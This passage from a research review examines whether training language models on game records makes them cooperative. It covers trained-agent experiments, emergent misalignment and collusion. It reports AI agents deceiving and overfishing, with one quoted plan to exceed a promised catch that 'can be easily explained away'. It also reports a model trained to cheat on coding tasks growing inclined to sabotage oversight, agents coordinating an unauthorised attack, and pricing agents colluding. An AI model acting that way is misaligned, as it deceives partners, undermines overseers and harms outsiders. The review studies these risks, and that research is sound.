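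One possible explanation is that these rates are averages over both teams. Hsing and colleagues state that the opponent in their main experiments always defected. If the trained team always cooperated against it, the average rate and combined score would be exactly 50% and zero. The reported 38% would then mean that the team with one muted agent cooperated in about 76% of rounds, so muting the agent would have done no harm.

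This is a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's definition of the cooperation rate as one team's choices. But the reported figures can't all describe one team's choices against an opponent that always defects. If a team defected in five of the ten rounds, both sides would defect in at least five, which would put the combined score at −30 or lower. Until Hsing and colleagues publish each team's figures separately, the test is weak evidence that the arguments mattered.

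### After the trained agents leave

If the untrained agents have adopted cooperation for themselves, they should keep cooperating when the trained agents leave. Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating steadily, then replaced every trained agent with an untrained one.

| Trained agents removed | Cooperation before (%) | Cooperation after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.0 |
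| 3 | 100.0 | 82.5 |

Cooperation fell each time but stayed well above the 24.8% rate for teams that had never included a trained agent. That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the baseline comes from only the three test versions, while the removal test also included stories from the training data. In the pandemic story, for example, cooperation hardly fell after the removal, but the original Qwen3-14B had already scored 138 out of 150 on that story when the researchers were choosing their models, though perhaps with a prompt that encouraged cooperation more.

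The remaining agents could also see the outcomes of earlier rounds, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern without accepting the reasons for it. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting a new game with agents that once played alongside a trained one. That would be a much better test of whether the agents had learned anything lasting.

### Facing a persistent defector

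The filter that removed retaliatory reasoning also removed the examples from which a model could learn to defend itself. It favoured records in which the team kept cooperating straight after the other side defected. The loss from continuing to cooperate is easy to calculate for an opponent that defects in all ten rounds, since the round multipliers add up to 25.

| Team's strategy | Team's points | Defector's points | Combined |
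|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −150 | 150 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | −78 | −66 | −144 |
| Always defect | −75 | −75 | −150 |

A team that always cooperates loses twice as much as one that always defects, and it gives the defector the highest score the game allows. A team that plays tit-for-tat loses only 3 points more than one that always defects, and the defector ends with a loss.

However, Hsing and colleagues measured success by combined points, and on that measure the exploited team does best. They don't report the trained team's own points. If its opponent always defected, a team of five trained agents that cooperated 96% of the time must have lost close to 150 points. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents, which learned to retaliate, did only slightly worse against greedy partners than greedy agents did.

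Liu and colleagues had Mistral-7B play only copies of itself, so their results don't show how it would respond to a persistent defector. It may have learned to retaliate without showing it, since its partners almost always cooperated.

### From team votes to trade

Hsing and colleagues also put agents trained only on the Red-Black Game into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice. Every agent needs both to survive, but half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they can help each other by trading. Agents meet in pairs, chat and negotiate a trade. Each can then honour the agreement or break it.

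The researchers compared a population of only trained agents with one of only untrained agents. They gave every agent the same instructions to behave as an exploiter.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This result is impressive because the trained agents had never seen this world and their training conflicted with their instructions. The survival figures show that the trades were useful as well as frequent. But all the agents had the same training, so none of them had to deal with an untrained cheat. The comparison also can't show whether they had become more cooperative or only less obedient to the instruction to exploit. As with GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal, some of the gain may come from completing negotiations without errors.

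Hsing and colleagues also interpret a rise in the trained agents' ratings of their own altruism during the simulation as a change of character. The average rating rose by 0.046 from −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too small a change to mean much.

Mixed populations are a better test of whether cooperation spreads. The researchers added trained agents to a population of untrained agents with neutral instructions and recorded how often two untrained agents completed a trade.

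| Share of trained agents | Whole simulation (%) | Steps 61 to 80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 38.2 | 55.3 |

Trained agents traded well with everyone, but untrained agents hardly changed how they treated each other until trained agents made up half the population. Even then, most of the improvement came late in the simulation. Many agents may have starved by then, so the later figures may partly reflect which ones survived. The trained agents in this test also had altruistic instructions, so not all of their influence came from training.

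In *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier version of the study, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues estimate that 20% of the agents in a group debate need to be trained, compared with about 50% when agents meet in pairs. The figure for debates is doubtful, because one trained agent in five achieved little in the trade war.

### How far from training did the tests go?

The table ranks the tests by how far they are from the training data. A new story for the same game is much closer to that data than a new game is, and the real tasks a model is used for are much further away than either.

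| What changed | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The team game in three new versions | 96% cooperation in trained teams, 25% in untrained ones |
| Payoffs | Neither study changed only the payoffs | None |
| Game | From public goods to the trust game | Cooperation rose from 35% to 100% |
| Kind of environment | From team votes to trading in Sugarscape | Completed trades rose from 22% to 92% |
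| Real agent work | Neither study tried it | None |

Even changing only the payoffs can show whether a model's cooperation depends on what cooperating achieves. *Coopshift* ran its games with 84 different sets of payoffs. In the public goods game, models trained on example answers cooperated 43% of the time when each unit contributed returned 0.8 to every player, and 34% when it returned 0.4. A model that contributes 100% of the time at one setting should face the same test, including returns so low that each contribution makes the group poorer. If it still contributes, its choices aren't based on the group's welfare. Lu and colleagues' selfish version failed a similar test by cooperating on its first move whatever the payoffs were.

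Besides the Mistral-7B results, Tennant and colleagues found that some strategies learned from moral rewards carried over to other simple games. Hsing and colleagues also tried a public goods game in which players could contribute any amount. Untrained agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 65.8 when the group included one trained agent, and to 73.4 when it included four.

The decision to honour or break a trade in Sugarscape is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, even though the game looks much further from the training data. These results are good evidence that imitation can make models cooperate in unfamiliar games. They don't show that the models can tell when cooperation is a mistake, because a model that always cooperates gets full marks in all these tests.

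### Does play in a game predict behaviour at work?

Outside games, the researchers in both studies tested only their trained models' general abilities, not how they handle practical work, where nobody spells out the payoffs. Qwen3-14B's score on 1,319 maths problems changed by one problem, and its coding score didn't change. Mistral-7B's scores also changed little. The training apparently didn't harm these skills, but the tests don't measure how a model treats others.

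Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment comes closest to linking game play with practical behaviour, and it isn't encouraging. The moral sellers charged the least, which would have been hard to predict just from how the models played the training game. The sellers were also simulated, so even this experiment was some way from real work.

A model's score in one game can be a poor guide to its play in another. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma but made the cooperative choice only 2% of the time in their trust game. *Coopshift* also found that the gap in cooperation between two stages of a model's training differed between single decisions and repeated play. A single game score probably predicts a model's behaviour at work no better.

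Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, described in the first section, is much closer to real work, but they didn't measure how the same models play games. A more direct test would be to give that task to teams of Qwen3-14B agents before and after Hsing and colleagues' training. A full test would also need agents that work for different people and could gain by letting each other down.

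## Can records of betrayal, or of cooperation, make a model worse?

A model trained on records of betrayal might learn to betray. A trainer can reduce that risk by choosing which players' moves the model is trained to imitate. But the model might also learn something broader, such as that people are untrustworthy or that it is the kind of agent that cheats.

No published study seems to have trained a model on transcripts of betrayal in these games and then measured its behaviour elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' selfish version of GPT-4o comes closest, but its 400 training examples were calculations in which no partner had been promised anything. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) covers a related problem, misalignment in models that compete for audiences, but it doesn't involve betrayed partners. The best evidence comes from other kinds of training data.

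### Reading that people exploit each other

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI assistants, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, but no game logs. Another model wrote the documents in matched sets that shared a task and setting but gave users different motives. In one set, researchers use AI for literature reviews. They make findings accessible to others in the prosocial version, and leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in the antisocial version. A third version described users who pursued legitimate goals of their own, and a fourth described users who just wanted the task done. Each version had 12,358 training documents.

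The models then played the investor in a trust game, with $10 to send. Some saw a record of the trustee's ten past exchanges with other people. In some trials a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest. The table shows the average amount sent, in dollars.

| Past record | Who decides the return | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
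| Generous | A person | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Generous | A user of AI assistants | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Exploitative | A person | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Exploitative | A random device | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

After an exploitative record, the antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device, so its distrust was specific to people and not a general dislike of risk or of giving money away. However, sending almost nothing to someone who has cheated ten others is sensible. Sending $7.19 to the device is strange, because ten poor returns are a warning about a device too, unless the model treated those returns as bad luck.

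The original model is also an odd baseline, because it sent more to a person with an exploitative record ($3.93) than to one with no record ($1.54). The antisocial model sent $3.47 to a person with no record, so the training hadn't simply made it less willing to invest. Comparing the prosocial and antisocial models is more informative, since both had the same amount of extra training.

The antisocial model also behaved worse outside the game. It attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Seeing five requests with helpful purposes before one with an ambiguous purpose did not lower its suspicion. Yet it was also the model most willing to help with malicious requests. On a small test of eight open-ended questions that tend to reveal hostile attitudes, a grader gave its answers an average alignment score of 23 out of 100, compared with 84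 for the original model.

These results seem to depend more on the motives of the people in the documents than on the documents' mood or descriptions of AI. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on sad stories in which nobody was to blame, and it didn't become suspicious of users. A copy trained on text about misaligned AI scored 85 for alignment, about the same as the original.

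A small share of antisocial text changed the model's stated beliefs. The model endorsed antisocial claims about users 64% of the time when antisocial documents made up 1% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and ordinary web text made up the rest, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The 1% amounted to about 130 documents, each used roughly three times in training. The effect on behaviour is less clear. The model sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 at the 1% share and $3.51 when all the text was antisocial. Kumar and colleagues don't claim to have found the smallest amount that has an effect.

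### One bad agent in a fishery

Kumar and colleagues also had their models play the GovSim fishery, in which five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model. The table shows how many groups kept the fishery from collapsing for twelve months.

| Group | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
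| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A single antisocial agent was enough to ruin every group. With Qwen, it privately planned to mislead the others in the first month of every run. In 82% of the months after it made a promise, it caught more than it had promised. In one run it took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to a limit of 10 when challenged. It then planned to take 12, on the grounds that the excess "can be easily explained away".

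The other agents also contributed to the collapse. In that run the lake had regrown to only 60 tons after the first month, enough to support a catch of 6 tons each, so the 10-ton limit was already too high. On average, the antisocial Qwen agent took 23.3 tons in the first month and the others took 10 each, which left about 73 tons after regrowth. Even if all five had kept to 10 tons from then on, the lake would have been empty by the end of the third month. The group needed to agree on a lower limit as well as stop the cheat.

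Groups made up entirely of prosocial models, which had been trained on text about helpful users, did worse at the fishing game than the original models, and it isn't clear why. The extra training had caused formatting errors, which a short repair stage reduced but didn't eliminate in Qwen, so some of the collapses may have had little to do with cooperation.

OLMo's trust-game results also differed from Qwen's. With no record, the antisocial OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, less than the original version ($2.3) or the prosocial one ($3.4), but it expected slightly more money back than the prosocial version did. After an exploitative record, the antisocial version sent $3.5 to a device and $1.5 to a person, a much smaller gap than Qwen's. The prosocial version sent the device more ($6.5), the reverse of the Qwen result. The damage done by one antisocial agent was therefore the most consistent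 finding across the two models.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to game logs. The antisocial documents presented exploitation as the usual reason for using AI, while a log shows only that one trustee kept the money. However, a model might learn much the same lesson from a large collection of logs in which trustees usually keep the money, even if no log states it.

### From a narrow fault to a general one

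A model can also become worse by imitating bad answers in a single field. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

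Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice in the same fields didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, so the problem isn't limited to imitation.

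Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to portray many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad answers makes the model more likely to portray characters who would give such answers, and to show those characters' other habits as well. They found an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

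If this is right, the danger of a betrayal record depends on what kind of character the defector resembles. A bare "B" in a table of moves could come from any sensible player, whereas a trustee who promises half, keeps everything and then invents an excuse is much more like a villain. Transcripts with conversation may therefore be riskier to imitate than lists of moves, even though they are more useful for teaching a model about broken promises. Nobody has tested this. The nearest experiment to selfish play is by Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. Although the model didn't become broadly misaligned, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

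Mixing in good examples helps, but the amount needed varies by subject. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and changed the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature for toxic characters was already more active at 5%, when the usual tests still showed no misalignment, so a trainer who relied on those tests alone could miss the early stages.

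Good examples can also repair a model afterwards. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer repair training, the model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code. By analogy, training a model on good advice might stop it from sounding malicious in general but not from cheating in a trust game. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave a model that passes ordinary tests but still misbehaves when particular contexts trigger it. A trainer should therefore also test a repaired model on prompts that resemble the original games.

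Model size may matter too. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw a much weaker effect in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B than in GPT-4o. But Wang and colleagues cite later work in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Small models can still become misaligned, and finding no misalignment in one would be weak evidence that a large model is safe to train on the same records.

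### Drift while playing

A model can answer a personality questionnaire differently after playing a game, without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire before and after five-round games with two other players. The games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and the players could talk to each other. In some groups, all three players had the same neutral but competitive instructions. In others, one player had those instructions, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told to win by any means, including lying.

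The table shows how the scores of the player with the neutral instructions changed, in percentage points. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others.

| Model | Agreeableness, similar players | Agreeableness, mixed players | Machiavellianism, similar players | Machiavellianism, mixed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
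| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Chang and colleagues call this misalignment contagion. The name fits Llama and DeepSeek fairly well, since a malicious player made their scores worse. But DeepSeek also became more Machiavellian among similar players, none of them malicious, so competition itself seems to explain part of the change. Qwen became less Machiavellian, and gpt-oss hardly changed.

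Repeating the instructions during the game made the drift worse, perhaps because they began by telling the model that it was a competitive game player. Adding statements of the values that the model had endorsed before the game worked better. In mixed groups, Llama's agreeableness fell by 6 points with these statements, compared with 46 when the researchers repeated only the instructions.

These are questionnaire answers, and a model that calls itself ruthless after a game may not act ruthlessly in other work. Playing the game also doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation should start without the drift. The drift could become lasting if a trainer fine-tuned the model on what it said late in such games.

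### The need for some betrayal

Removing every betrayal from the training data would produce what Baker warned of, a model that first encounters cheating after deployment. Kumar and colleagues' prosocial model sent $4.3 to someone who had exploited ten people in a row. The original model sent almost as much, so the prosocial training probably wasn't the main reason, but training on text about helpful users clearly hadn't made the model careful.

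The model sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges, but more evidence against the trustee made it more generous. This suggests that it had no stable rule for dealing with cheats.

The fishery shows why groups need such rules too, since agents that never object are easy to cheat. A grader that labelled the discussions in the mixed OLMo groups found no disagreement and no talk of punishment in 1,162 contributions from the original agents.

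A model can learn to be careful without becoming hostile, as the Advantage Alignment agents of Piche and colleagues did.

For imitation training, a sensible compromise is to leave the betrayal in the history and train only on a good response to it, such as the investor's smaller transfer in the earlier three-round example. The model would then practise responding to betrayal but not committing it. This might also weaken the effect that Kumar and colleagues found, because their models learned to reproduce the antisocial text, but no one has tested this. The data would also need plenty of honest trustees, so that the model learns to tell them from dishonest ones instead of distrusting everyone.

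### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

Cooperation between players can harm people who aren't in the game. Suppose two bakers each choose a price of $3 or $4 for a loaf that costs $2 to make. Customers buy 100 loaves in total if the lower price is $3, and 80 if both bakers charge $4. They all go to the cheaper baker, or divide equally if the prices match. The table shows the bakers' profits in dollars, with the row baker's first.

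| | Other baker charges $4 | Other baker charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $4** | 80, 80 | 0, 100 |
| **Charge $3** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $4 is cooperation. If both bakers cooperate, their combined profit rises from $100 to $160. But the 80 customers who still buy bread pay $80 more in total, and another 20 go without. The customers lose more than the bakers gain, yet collective welfare rises by $60 because it includes only the players' payoffs.

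Selfish learners can arrive at collusion on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, each rewarded with its own profit. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. This reciprocity, with retaliation followed by forgiveness, kept prices high.

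In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Lu and colleagues' moral sellers charged less than the original GPT-4o, so training on cooperative choices needn't lead to collusion. But if a method designed to move two players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation worked in the bakers' game, it would teach the bakers to charge $4.

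Agents can also cooperate on something that none of them should be doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had coordinated in an unauthorised attack. If agents were scored only on how well they worked together, they could score highly for such behaviour, and an agent that refused to join would count as a defector.

### What the records need to include

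The moves alone don't show whether cooperation is good or bad. In a transcript, five sellers might agree to bring less to market and then keep their word. If they are the fishermen from GovSim, their restraint keeps the lake from collapsing, so their customers also get more fish. If they are a cartel with plenty of stock, their customers get less and pay more, even though the conversation could be almost the same.

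A dataset therefore has to record who outside the game was affected, and how. It also has to record whether the players had the right to do what they did, because cooperation that harms an outsider isn't always wrong. The table gives examples.

| What the players did | Effect on outsiders | Legitimate? | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishermen agreed on a sustainable catch | More fish for customers over the year | Yes | Keep the agreement |
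| A shop and a courier offered faster delivery | A rival shop lost customers | Yes | Keep the agreement |
| Two bakers agreed to charge $4 | Customers paid more or went without | No | Refuse or withdraw |
| Agents shared stolen passwords | The owners lost control of their accounts | No | Refuse and report it |

Kumar and colleagues' documents show one way to build such data. They define a prosocial user as someone who aims to help others and uses legitimate means. A self-advancing user can pursue a personal goal as long as it respects other people's rights. Matched game records could similarly keep the moves and payoffs the same while changing who bears the loss or whether the players have permission.

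Labelling these records would take more judgement than labelling moves. Chan and colleagues' paid checkers often failed to recognise a prisoner's dilemma, and deciding whether an agreement is legitimate may require knowledge of the law, the players' instructions and what the people affected had agreed to. Without that work, a filter that keeps only cooperative play would bias the data towards collusion. It would discard the record of a baker who breaks the agreement and goes back to charging $3, and keep the records of bakers who went on charging $4.
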